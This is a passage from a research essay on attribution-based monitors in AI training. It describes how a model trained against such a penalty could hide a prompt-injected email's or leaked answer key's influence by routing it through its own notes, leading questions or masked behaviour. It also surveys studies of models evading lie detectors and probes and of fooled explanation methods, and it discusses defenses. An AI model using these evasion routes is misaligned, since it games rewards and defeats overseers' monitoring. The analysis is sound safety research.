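The first premise is doubtful in the mailbox example. If a grader looks only at the summary, forwarding the payroll file earns the assistant nothing, so g is zero. The indirect route then earns −λα − c, and the assistant has no incentive to develop it. I expect many ordinary prompt injections to be like this.

Even then, a penalty might not remove an indirect route that the assistant already uses. If α and c are also zero, working from notes earns the same reward as ignoring the email. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that when several solutions earn the same reward, reinforcement learning tends toward the one closest to the starting model. An assistant that already copies instructions into its notes could therefore keep doing so.

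The premise is much more likely to hold for the answer key. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which uses causal diagrams to work out what an optimal agent would respond to, states formally that if every optimal policy depends on a piece of information, the best achievable reward is lower without it. For an optimal agent, g is the size of that drop. The cases to worry about are therefore leaked answers, hints and anything else that helps the model satisfy its grader.

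The second premise fails if the monitor measures total influence, because then no route can keep the influence while lowering the score. Developers can also remove particular blind spots. *LOTAPO* (2026) uses a leave-one-out score as a reward for search agents. It replaces one search turn with a placeholder and measures how much less likely the correct answer becomes. Before scoring, it drops the agent's final reasoning, which would otherwise reveal the answer even without the search turn. Developers could likewise drop an assistant's notes before computing a penalty. However, LOTAPO leaves the other search turns in place, and these could also carry the information.

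A monitor can make many mistakes without having a blind spot. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model reinforcement learning with a grader that makes random errors in *Rate or Fate?*. As long as the grader rewards good responses more often than bad ones, the errors slow learning but don't change its end result. Wong and colleagues found something similar with artificial monitors, which they built by flipping correct labels at random. Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

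A leave-one-out monitor that holds the notes fixed misses the same route every time, so a model can learn to use that route.

### Whether training finds the route

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a language model tries. In Rad and colleagues' model, a strategy with zero initial probability stays at zero, however much reward it would bring. This seems like the best reason to doubt that laundering will appear, because the agents in the CausalArmor tests, which had no such training, rarely carried an attacker's goal forward in their notes.

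Many developers also penalize a model for drifting from its starting point. The usual measure of drift is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/β)

where β is the weight on drift. Suppose the assistant starts out ignoring the key half the time and laundering once in 10,000 attempts, so the odds against laundering are 5,000 to 1. Laundering earns 0.30 more. With β = 0.1, the odds improve by a factor of exp(3), or about 20, and laundering remains rare at 250 to 1 against. With β = 0.03, they improve by a factor of about 22,000, and laundering becomes more than four times as common as ignoring the key.

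Cundy and Gleave (2025) saw this effect in practice in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They trained language models using labels that depended on a lie detector, with the highest reward for lies the detector missed. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong KL penalty kept the models almost entirely honest, but with a weak penalty about 90% of responses were undetected lies. With the weakest penalty, the model wrote every answer to the same template, which began "Responding with caution."

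Exploration also affected the deception rate. An algorithm that learned from the model's own attempts produced deception rates above 85% with weaker detectors, while one that learned from fixed pairs of responses stayed under 25% with realistic detectors.

Experiments on reward hacking suggest that it is hard to predict whether and when a model will discover a hack. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that only two of eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. But fine-tuning the models beforehand on data with just 1.2% hacking examples had a large effect on what they learned later. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the starting model isn't enough to predict when hacking will begin, because the order of the training problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate can all change the timing.

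Training can also find strategies that the starting model rarely uses. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model to simplify Boolean circuits. Afterwards, it could find compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. It had combined simple steps it already knew into larger ones. Laundering through notes needs only two steps, writing down a fact and using it later, and language models do both constantly. So this premise seems likely to hold for notes in plain language, and less likely to hold for something elaborate like a private code.

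### Whether the route pays

Even a route that training finds may earn less than honest work. Wong and colleagues' coding rewards show how the comparison comes out with realistic numbers. Passing the tests earned 3.0 and code that compiled earned 0.5, so a hack earned 3.5 before any penalty. With a penalty of 3.0 and a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the expected reward for hacking was:

3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

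An honest attempt solved the problem about 35% of the time and triggered a false alarm 10% of the time:

0.35 × 3.0 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Honesty is the better strategy here, but on the same figures it would not be if the monitor's accuracy fell below about 83%. The comparison also depends on how hard the problems are. When Wong and colleagues added easier problems, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%. A developer can therefore discourage laundering by improving the monitor or by making it easier to succeed without the forbidden span.

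*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging counterexample. They used probes on a language model's internal activity to reward it for correcting or retracting its own false claims. A separate grader with web search confirmed that the corrections and retractions got better over training, rather than merely looking better to the probes. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behavior was easier than evading the probe, though they allow that more training might change this. Admitting uncertainty is also a fairly easy way to earn reward, whereas an assistant that gives up an answer key may have no easy alternative.

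Strong penalties can also work. *hacktrace* (2026) subtracts a monitor's score from the reward for passing visible tests. A 14-billion-parameter model cheated in 95.9% of its passing solutions without the penalty and in 4.0% with a penalty weight of 10. Weak penalties failed, and a penalty based on word frequencies failed because the model changed its wording.

However, a monitor's average performance can make evasion look less rewarding than it is. Cundy and Gleave assigned +2 to an undetected lie, +1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie. If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, a typical lie has an expected reward of 2 − 3t, which exceeds the reward for the truth only when t is below one third. Yet models that learned from their own attempts became overwhelmingly deceptive with detectors that caught as many as about 70% of lies. They probably stopped telling typical lies and learned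 to tell the kind that the detector missed. Similarly, the α that matters for laundering is the one on the best route that training finds, and it could be far lower than the average over all indirect routes.

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, heavier penalties suppressed more hacking but were also associated with more evasion of probes. When the penalty was scaled to the monitor's score and set at twice the reward for correct code, the model degenerated into giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

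### Whether anyone fixes the monitor in time

A developer can adjust a monitor that has stopped working. Cundy and Gleave found that many lies from their deceptive models scored below the detector threshold used in training, but still much higher than truthful responses. Lowering the threshold would have caught many of these lies, but also raised more false alarms.

A model that successfully launders influence can have the same low score as an honest one, so it is hard to tell that anything needs fixing. Checking with a second monitor helps only if it has different weaknesses. When Wong and colleagues' model learned to fool one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges it had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%. Two attribution monitors that both hold the notes fixed would presumably share a blind spot too. A developer would need to rerun at least some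 tasks without the span and let the model write everything again.

### Why laundering doesn't require an intention to deceive

None of the five premises mentions the model's goals or what it knows about the monitor. Rad and colleagues compare reinforcement learning to natural selection, using an equation from evolutionary biology:

rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

Here pᵢ is the probability of strategy i, fᵢ is its reward and f̄ is the average reward. Strategies that earn more than average become more common.

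Suppose the assistant starts out using the key directly 90% of the time, ignoring it 8% of the time and working from notes 2% of the time. With the rewards above, the average is −0.084. Both alternatives to direct use therefore grow at first, and a developer would see the penalty working. But the ratio of laundering to ignoring the key grows as exp(0.30t), where t is training time. It starts at 1 to 4, and by t = 10 it is about 5 to 1. (Practical algorithms rescale the rewards, which changes the speed.)

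The notes that helped the assistant get a low score might have begun as a habit of writing things down. The model doesn't need to represent the monitor or have a goal of avoiding it, so an honest-sounding chain of thought wouldn't be good evidence against laundering. There may be no plan to disclose.

### Penalizing through a number or through a gradient

How the score enters training probably affects which kind of laundering appears. With a black-box reward, the training update sees only a number for each response. It changes the model's parameters in the direction

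(r_task − λ·a(S,Y)) × ∇ log P(T,Y|C)

where T is the notes and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. This makes the whole response more likely if it scored well, including the notes. If a particular style of note made the email look unimportant, the update reinforces that style.

With a differentiable penalty, the update adjusts the parameters to lower the score itself on text the model has already written. For a leave-one-out score, the direction is

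−λ∇ log P(Y|C,T) + λ∇ log P(Y|C without S,T)

The first term makes the forwarding command less likely when the malicious email is present, but the second makes it more likely when the email is absent, which is the distortion described earlier. A developer could prevent this by treating the second probability as a constant, and I'm not aware of a reason not to.

A differentiable penalty can also damage monitors that read a model's internal activity, as Fel and colleagues showed with probes. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, found the same with a different monitor, prepared on a 20-billion-parameter model before it learned to hack. After 720 steps with a differentiable penalty, they fed known hacking responses through the model, and the monitor's original alarm no longer went off. The text had not changed, so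 the model's internal activity must have. When they used the monitor only to adjust rewards, it still caught nearly all of these responses, and hacking stayed near zero in all three runs.

Black-box rewards can still make a monitor less effective. In Wong and colleagues' runs with a probe, the model first found hacks that the probe already missed. Once hacking was common, the model's internal activity also shifted, which lowered the probe's score even though no gradient had passed through the probe. Dropping flagged responses from training, instead of penalising them, prevented the shift but not the hacking.

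Prasad and colleagues avoided the problem by running their probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could change its score only by changing its text. A frozen copy could also compute attribution scores, which would stop the trained model from lowering its score through hidden computation. But the copy would still read the notes, so it would give the email a low score when the notes were sufficient by themselves. As training changed the model, the copy could also become a less accurate stand-in for it.

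### Two hard cases

An assistant that copies an answer key into its notes to keep the attribution score down is clearly laundering the key's influence. The case is less clear when a span affects the output through a person or a valid argument.

Suppose an email from a supplier gives a new account number, and the developer has forbidden the assistant from letting emails determine where payments go. The user reads the email and writes, "Pay them at the new account, 4471." The assistant pays. Deleting only the email would hardly change the probability of the payment, because the user's message also contains the number. But if you replayed the whole conversation without the email, the user might never mention the account. On a literal reading, then, the email has a low attribution score but a high total influence.

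It would be odd to call this laundering, because the user has the authority to choose the account and the assistant did what the user asked. A sensible fix is to regenerate only the model's text and keep what people write fixed. The email then has almost no total influence on the payment.

But the fix creates a loophole, because an assistant under a penalty might learn to ask, "Shall I use account 4471?" and treat a quick "yes" as the user's decision. Computer security has a similar problem with endorsement, which is when a program starts to trust data from an untrusted source. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) discusses a program that generates a random secret bit x, shows it to one party, accepts a bit y in return, and publishes x XOR y (1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match). The program is supposed to hide y. But the party that saw x can leak another secret bit z by sending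 z XOR x as y, which makes the program publish z. Each step looks acceptable, but the program leaks z because it trusts an input that was chosen using its own earlier output.

It seems right to hold a user's message fixed only when the assistant didn't prompt it. If training makes leading questions more common while payments to accounts given in emails continue at the same rate, the assistant is routing the emails' influence through the user.

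In the other case, the assistant sees a leaked answer, 19, looks for a derivation that leads to it, and finds a valid one. Anyone who checks the derivation will accept it, and if the derivation is kept, deleting the leaked answer doesn't change the final answer.

The key's influence depends on what the assistant would have done without it. If the assistant solves the problem 35% of the time without the key and 95% with it, the key's total influence is 60 percentage points, and a penalty that produced this behavior has caused laundering. If the assistant solves the problem 98% of the time without the key, the key can add at most 2 points. The validity of the derivation doesn't affect this, so the same text could be laundering if a weak model wrote it and honest work if a strong one did.

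Whether this kind of laundering is bad depends on the developer's aim. A hint that leads to a correct proof is harmless if the developer wants correct proofs, but using it is cheating if the developer is testing what the model can do unaided. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, also separate finding an influence from judging it, in their case for programs that use personal data. Their algorithm finds intermediate computations that are strongly associated with protected information and affect the output, then leaves a person to judge whether each use is appropriate. However, they assume that whoever runs the program isn't trying to evade the algorithm, whereas training against a monitor creates pressure to evade it.

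Datta and colleagues give an example of what they call masked proxy use, which also exposes a weakness in measuring total influence. A retailer infers from purchases which customers are pregnant and sends them advertisements for baby products. To hide this, it sends the same advertisements to customers who aren't pregnant but rarely look at its marketing. Receiving an advertisement is then no longer associated with pregnancy, although the retailer still infers pregnancy and acts on it.

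An assistant could do something similar by sending the payroll file to an attacker when the email asks for it and to a colleague when it doesn't. It would send the file in every run, so the email would have no total influence on whether the file goes out. The developer would see the email's influence only if they also recorded where the file goes.

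## Changing an explanation without changing behaviour

Researchers used attribution scores, which they usually call explanations, to interpret the decisions of image and text classifiers long before anyone applied the scores to AI agents. For example, a heatmap might show which part of a scan led a model to diagnose a tumour. In about 2017, researchers began attacking these explanations and found that they can change completely while the classifier's predictions stay almost the same. Training a language model with an attribution penalty could likewise change its attribution scores while leaving its behaviour almost the same.

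### Same predictions, different explanations

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank that discriminates against women. The bank scores each loan applicant as

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is on a similar scale. A gradient explanation measures how fast the score changes with each input, so it gives 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, which exposes the bank. Now suppose everyone pays 40% of their income in tax. The bank adds taxes as an input and changes its rule to

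0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes)

The last term is zero for every real applicant, so no decisions change. But the gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. An auditor who ranks the inputs by gradient would conclude that the bank's decisions depend almost entirely on income and taxes.

Deleting inputs one at a time doesn't expose the trick. If the auditor sets income to zero and leaves taxes unchanged, the last term becomes very negative, so income looks decisive. No real applicant pays income tax on no income, so the bank can choose any output for that case.

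Gender's score is still 0.9, though, and only its rank has fallen, so a monitor with a fixed threshold for gender would still flag it. To lower the score, the bank needs an input that duplicates gender, such as the applicant's title. If every man is "Mr" and every woman "Ms", the bank can use 0.9 × title + 0.1 × income and make the same decisions. Gender then has a gradient of zero, and deleting it changes no decisions. An assistant does much the same thing when it copies an email into its notes and then works from the notes.

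Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, but real digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, since most combinations of pixels look like static. Training fixes how the model's output changes as one realistic digit turns into another. It doesn't fix what happens in the other directions, and these contribute most of the gradient. So for any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier with the same outputs on all realistic data whose explanations match the target, with a mean squared error of at most

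d/D

Here D is the number of inputs and d is the number of directions in which real data vary. This assumes scores are scaled to between −0.5 and 0.5. If digits varied in 15 directions, the error would be at most 15/784, or about 0.02.

They also showed that training can find such classifiers. They trained image classifiers to produce explanations shaped like the number 42, whatever the image showed. Accuracy changed by only about 0.2 percent.

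### Attacks that change the input

An attacker can also change an explanation by slightly altering the input instead of the model. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if someone can alter an image so that it looks the same to a person and gets the same label, but has a substantially different explanation. They found such images for three widely used explanation methods on two image datasets. One of their concerns was doctors using heatmap explanations to decide where to take a biopsy.

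A simple example is a function that outputs the larger of its two inputs, x₁ and x₂. At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1.00, and the gradient attributes it entirely to x₁. Changing each input by 0.01, to (0.99, 1.00), leaves the output at 1.00 but shifts the whole attribution to x₂. Many neural networks similarly consist of a huge number of flat pieces joined at creases, where the gradient can change abruptly.

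In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can choose the new explanation. They almost invisibly altered a picture of a dog so that its explanation matched that of a cat picture. In another case, they made the heatmap display the words "this explanation was manipulated." They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. The network's label never changed, and its outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

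They trace the problem to curvature. All the inputs that give a certain output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient always points at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the output. For a smooth network, and gradients scaled to length 1, they prove that

change in explanation ≤ largest curvature × distance along the surface

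For example, a circle of radius 0.01 has a curvature of 100, so a step of 0.01 along it turns the gradient by one radian, or about 57 degrees. At a crease the curvature is infinite, and the bound gives no protection. The distance in the formula also follows the surface, which may wind so much that two nearly identical images can be far apart.

Someone who writes a malicious email could try to exploit this by choosing words that get a low score. The assistant in training doesn't choose the emails it receives, but it writes notes that become part of its input at the next step, so it could learn to write notes that happen to lower the email's gradient score. We can't infer from the image experiments how easy that would be, because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.01.

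### Attacks that change the model

Changing the model is closer to what an attribution penalty does. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took three image classifiers and trained them further with the loss

classification loss + λ × explanation loss

In one version, the explanation loss was the sum of the absolute scores of the pixels that had originally scored highest. This has the same form as an attribution penalty with those pixels as the forbidden input. The results below are for Grad-CAM, which computes scores from gradients at a late layer of the network.

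| Model | Images on which the scores fell enough to count as fooled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 96.0% | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| ResNet50 | 99.9% | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 98.3% | 74.4% | 73.1% |

To test whether the low scores meant that DenseNet121 had stopped using those pixels, Heo and colleagues altered pixels in order of importance. When they followed the original model's ranking, the retrained model's predictions worsened about as much as the original model's. Following the retrained model's own ranking did less damage than altering pixels in random order. So the retrained model still relied on roughly the same pixels as before, and only their scores had changed. This fits the definition of laundering, although Heo and colleagues report the test for only one of their retrained models.

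Similar penalties have also worked as intended. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes two earlier studies, including one in which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez penalized gradients on inputs that people had marked as irrelevant. The resulting models were accurate without relying on known spurious clues. These results may differ from Heo and colleagues' because the models had to give up different information. The highest-scoring pixels in a photograph usually show the object itself, so Heo and colleagues' models probably couldn't ignore them and stay accurate. A model can ignore a spurious clue if it has better evidence, as with the waterbirds in Fel and colleagues' experiments.

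Heo and colleagues' attacks sometimes failed. They tried to swap the explanations for an elephant and a fire truck in the same picture. Using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backward through the network, they succeeded on about 95% of images with VGG19 and on none with DenseNet121. Attacks on one method also didn't reliably fool another. The three models in the table fooled relevance propagation on only 30.9%, 5.3% and 1.9% of images, so an auditor with a second method would often have noticed something wrong.

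### Hiding from methods that delete or alter inputs

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) attacked two methods that don't use gradients. Both run the model on many altered versions of an input and use the results to estimate how much each feature matters. ContextCite similarly deletes random sentences and fits a linear model.

Many of the altered inputs look unrealistic, such as a teenager with forty years of work experience. A model that can recognize them can treat them differently:

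- On realistic inputs, it bases its decision on race.
- On inputs that look altered, it bases its decision on a harmless feature.

The team's *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) reports results for LIME on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The original classifier used only race. The attack made LIME credit the harmless feature instead in 100% of cases, while the classifier's decisions about real people stayed the same. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reproduces a SHAP example from the original study, in which unrelated features came to rank above race in a model that predicted crime rates.

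A leave-one-out score could have the same weakness. Suppose the monitor deletes one of five emails but leaves the assistant's notes, which mention all five. If the model kept the forwarding command likely whenever the notes mentioned a missing email, the deleted email's score would be close to zero. Unlike with the cruder distortion described earlier, the assistant could still behave perfectly in ordinary clean mailboxes.

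A differentiable penalty would push the model toward this solution, unless the developer held constant the probability computed without the email. If the score were just a number attached to each response, training would change the model's behavior on edited contexts only as a side effect.

### Drowning out the real gradients

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) hid what a text classifier relied on by adding a second, smaller network's output to the classifier's own. The second network gives nearly the same output for every text, so it rarely affects the prediction, but its gradients are large enough to dominate those of the original.

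A nearly constant output can have a large gradient. For example, 0.001 × sin(1,000,000x) stays within 0.001 of zero, but its slope reaches 1,000.

In one test, Wang and colleagues trained the added network to raise the first word's gradient score. On movie reviews, the first word had the highest score 8.3% of the time in the original model and 99.5% of the time in the combined model, although the two models' predictions matched on 99% of reviews. The researchers also hid gender bias in a model that classified people as surgeons or physicians from their biographies. The scores of gender pronouns fell from 15% above the average word's score to 56% below it.

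Integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, were much harder to fool. The first word ranked highest in 2.2% of reviews before the attack and 2.8% after. Rapid ups and downs in the gradients tend to cancel out in the sum. But the figure rose to 47.8% when the team also trained the original network to have small gradients. Anders and colleagues' image classifiers also fooled integrated gradients.

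Wang and colleagues calculate each word's score as a share of the total, and their basic attack makes other words' gradients larger. This attack could help a model if the penalty used the forbidden span's share, as CAGE does, but not if it used the span's raw score. With a share-based penalty, an assistant could lower the malicious email's share by making its command depend on more of the irrelevant text around the email, without using the email any less.

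### Misleading scores that nobody designed

Low attribution scores can also arise without any attack. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034 because the function has leveled off. A score based on that gradient would be low despite the input's large effect on the output.

The gradient of a log-probability has the same problem when a model becomes very confident. In a simple yes-or-no model, it is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability of the chosen output. Suppose the assistant's decision to forward the file depends only on the email, and training makes the model respond about three times as strongly to the email, which raises P from 0.9 to 0.999. The gradient score falls by a factor of about 32. If the probability of forwarding the file is 0.5 without the email, a leave-one-out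 score rises slightly, from 0.59 to 0.69.

A model could easily reach this state by accident, since training often makes models more confident. Developers can avoid this particular problem by taking the gradient of the model's raw output before it is converted to probabilities. Anders and colleagues describe this as the convention for classifiers.

In April 2026, Nadaf's *reward-lens* reported a more surprising mismatch in two reward models, which grade a language model's responses during training. Each has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. The grade is the sum of contributions from the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much each of the 64 components added.

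Nadaf ranked the components by these contributions and by their causal effects, then compared the rankings. To measure an effect, Nadaf replaced a component's activity on a good response with its activity on a worse one, ran the rest of the model again, and recorded how much the grade changed. The average correlation between the rankings was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other. It would be near 1 if the contributions were a good guide to causal importance.

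In one case, the feed-forward part of the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.60, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Doing the same to the first layer's feed-forward part changed the grade by 30.31. The first layer adds little to the grade directly, but every later layer builds on its output, so most of its influence is indirect. Nadaf suggests that other pathways compensate for changes in late layers, but this doesn't explain the last layer very well, since almost nothing comes after it.

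There are only six correlations, one for each model in each of three categories, and each comes from a single pair of responses. They also concern parts of a network, not spans of text. Still, nobody had tampered with either model, and even an exact calculation of direct contributions was a poor guide to what caused the grade.

*Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) describes another mismatch between behaviour and explanation that arises without manipulation. Classifiers can perform similarly but have different explanations if they use different measures of distance between data points.

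Sarpong and Commey argue that many such problems come from choices that researchers leave unstated. Their taxonomy sorts attribution methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, which path to follow between the two, how to alter the input, and how to pass credit through a network. They conclude that no method is free of assumptions. One study they cite compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5.

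An attribution monitor can delete an email, blank it out or replace it with a harmless one. These methods measure slightly different effects, so their scores may disagree even for an honest model. A developer comparing monitors would need to know how much the scores differed before training to tell whether training had increased the disagreement.

### Defenses and their limits

The classic attacks used models with at most a few hundred million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Baniecki and Biecek's survey covers more than 50 papers, including some on later attacks that poison the training data or make explanations misleading only when a trigger is present. Most of the attacks it lists target images or tables, and few target text. It also describes many defenses.

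To address the curvature problem, Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network's creases into gentle bends, but only when they compute the explanation. In the earlier example, where the output is the larger of two numbers, a smoothed gradient would assign about 0.5025 of the credit to x₁ and 0.4975 to x₂ at the first point, and the reverse at the second, so the explanation barely changes. Their method takes a single forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad, an older method with a similar effect, averages the gradients from 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input.

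Attackers who know about the smoothing can still target it, though with much less success. The evidence on attacks that change the model is mixed. Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10% of VGG19's top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's first five guesses) to get a convincing result against SmoothGrad. But Wang and colleagues' combined model fooled SmoothGrad easily, making it rank the first word highest in 98.3% of reviews.

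Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that points in directions in which real data vary. The bank's original rule and its rule with taxes then have identical explanations. In the version with titles, gender and title always change together, so each would get 0.45 and gender would no longer score zero. For an assistant, the equivalent would be to change the email and the notes together, as they would change in a real run.

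Those directions are hard to find. Finding them for a dataset of small color photographs took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and it isn't obvious how to find them for emails.

One defense against Slack and colleagues' attack is to query the model only on realistic inputs. For example, a monitor could replace the malicious email with an ordinary one instead of leaving a gap. Baniecki and Biecek describe several such defenses, including one that discards altered inputs that look abnormal. In their example, it partly recovered the original explanation. Sarpong and Commey point out that generating realistic replacements usually takes another model, which someone then has to validate.

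*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) changes the model instead. If you paint over the sky in a photograph of a camel, a classifier that never used the sky may still stop recognizing the camel, because the picture now looks strange. The paper's method trains the classifier to give the same output when irrelevant regions are missing, while staying close to the original classifier's predictions. The paper tests the method only on images, and the resulting explanations describe the adapted classifier, not the original. The second limitation would matter less to a developer who is training an assistant anyway and could teach it to handle contexts with missing emails.

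Auditors can also combine several methods, since most attacks target only one. Wang and colleagues recommend using methods that are as different as possible. But if a developer puts all of them into the penalty, training rewards the model for lowering every score, so the developer would be wise to keep at least one out of training.

Most of these defenses aim at a more accurate measure of direct influence, so they wouldn't catch influence that passes through the assistant's notes.

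### Whether ordinary training would find these solutions

Most of these changes were deliberate. Anders and colleagues trained for an explanation that matched a chosen picture, Slack and colleagues hand-built their switch between realistic and altered inputs, and Wang and colleagues trained a separate network to mislead. Their results show that a model can have misleading scores, but not that a developer would produce such a model by accident.

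Wang and colleagues report some evidence that such models can be hard to find by training. They first tried training a text classifier's gradients without an added network, and in preliminary experiments this noticeably reduced accuracy. An attribution penalty is also applied to a single model, so it might have the same problem.

The intent behind the other attacks is a good reason to discount them as predictions, but it is a much weaker reason to discount the experiment by Heo and colleagues. They also wanted to deceive, but a developer who sincerely wanted the model to ignore certain pixels could have written the same loss function, and the reasons for choosing a loss function don't change its effect on training. In the case they checked, training lowered the scores without reducing the model's reliance on the pixels.

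The resemblance has limits, however. Heo and colleagues let the update pass through the explanation, so their result applies more to differentiable penalties than to scores used only as numbers. They also used gradient-based explanations, which are easier to distort than leave-one-out scores in some of the ways described above. Their classifiers could change how the scores related to the pixels, but they wrote no notes, so they could not copy the pixels' content into text and work from that.

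## Training models not to attend to forbidden words

The closest precedent for an attribution penalty on text is an experiment by Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They trained models to put almost no attention weight on certain words, but most of the models still used those words. At the time, researchers were using attention weights to check classifiers for gender bias, and the team wanted to show that a dishonest company could fool such an audit. But an honest developer could have used the same penalty to try to remove the bias.

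### The penalty and the tasks

The penalty is

R = −λ log(1 − αᵀm)

Here α lists the model's attention weights, one for each word, and the weights add up to 1. The mask m has a 1 for each forbidden word and a 0 for every other word, so αᵀm is the share of attention that goes to forbidden words. If that share is 90%, the penalty R is 2.3λ, and if it is 1%, R is 0.01λ. R is differentiable, and training adds it to the ordinary loss.

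BERT, the largest model in the experiment, has 12 attention heads in each layer. One version of the penalty averages over the heads. Another version penalizes only the head that gives forbidden words the most attention, in case an auditor checks the heads one at a time.

Pruthi and colleagues used four classification tasks:

- **Occupation:** tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. The forbidden words are gender words such as "she" and "Mr." Most of the surgeons were men, and the team kept only one in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians, which made gender a strong clue.
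- **Gender:** label Wikipedia biographies as male or female. The pronouns determine the label, and they are also the forbidden words.
- **Sentiment:** judge whether a movie review is positive. Each review comes with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and every word of the review is forbidden.
- **Letters:** predict from a reference letter whether a student got into graduate school. The student's rank and percentile are forbidden.

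They also trained models on text without the forbidden words, to see how well a model could do using only other clues. A penalized model that clearly beats this baseline is almost certainly still using the forbidden words.

Besides BERT, they tested two much smaller models. The recurrent model reads the text word by word in both directions and keeps a running summary. The embedding model looks up a list of numbers for each word and adds the lists together, weighted by attention. The table gives results for λ = 1, and the BERT figures are for the version that penalizes the worst head.

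| Task and model | Accuracy without forbidden words | Accuracy with them, no penalty | Accuracy with them and the penalty | Attention to them, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% | 97.4% | 99.7%, under 0.001% |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7%, under 0.0001% |
| Gender, recurrent | 63.3% | 100% | 100% | 96.8%, under 0.000001% |
| Gender, embedding | 66.8% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.2%, 0.8% |
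| Letters, BERT | 68.2% | 74.7% | 75.9% | 28.9%, under 0.01% |
| Letters, recurrent | 74.7% | 77.5% | 74.2% | 4.9%, under 0.01% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 96.2%, under 0.001% |
| Sentiment, recurrent | 49.1% | 76.9% | 61.0% | 77.7%, 0.07% |
| Sentiment, embedding | 48.9% | 70.7% | 48.4% | 48.4%, 8.7% |

In the occupation task, the penalty removed nearly all of BERT's attention to gender words without lowering its accuracy. The gap between 95.0% and 97.4% is small, about 120 of the 5,037 test biographies. The gender task gives stronger evidence, because no model got above 73% accuracy without the pronouns, but all three stayed above 99% with the penalty.

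The team's selection method favored this outcome. They saved a copy of each model after every pass through the training data, discarded the copies that had lost more than 2% of the original accuracy, and kept the one with the least attention to forbidden words. A model that had actually stopped using the pronouns would have failed the accuracy test. A developer who wants a capable assistant with a low attribution score might easily select models in the same way.

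### The reproduction

In *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021) repeated all of these tasks except the letters, which were private. They ran each experiment five times with different random seeds and confirmed the main result.

Some of their gaps were smaller. On occupation, BERT reached 95.8% without gender words and 97.2% with them and the penalty. On the gender task, its accuracy without pronouns was 82.3% instead of 72.8%, still far below the 99.9% it reached with the penalty. They also wrote their own version of BERT, and its accuracy on sentiment fell from about 91% to about 86% under the heavier penalty. Accuracy did not drop like this with the original code, so they suspect a difference in training settings.

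### Where the information went

Pruthi and colleagues set the recurrent model's attention to the pronouns to exactly zero after training, to find out how it managed without attending to them. It still labeled more than 99% of the biographies correctly. The model mixes each word with its neighbors before it applies attention, so its representation of an ordinary word next to "she" also contains the information that the person is a woman.

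The embedding model can't do this, because its words don't interact before attention. With attention to the pronouns set to zero, its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Training had produced a different workaround by making the pronouns' embeddings much larger. A word's contribution is its attention weight times its embedding, so a weight of 0.005 on an embedding of length 100 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on an embedding of length 1.

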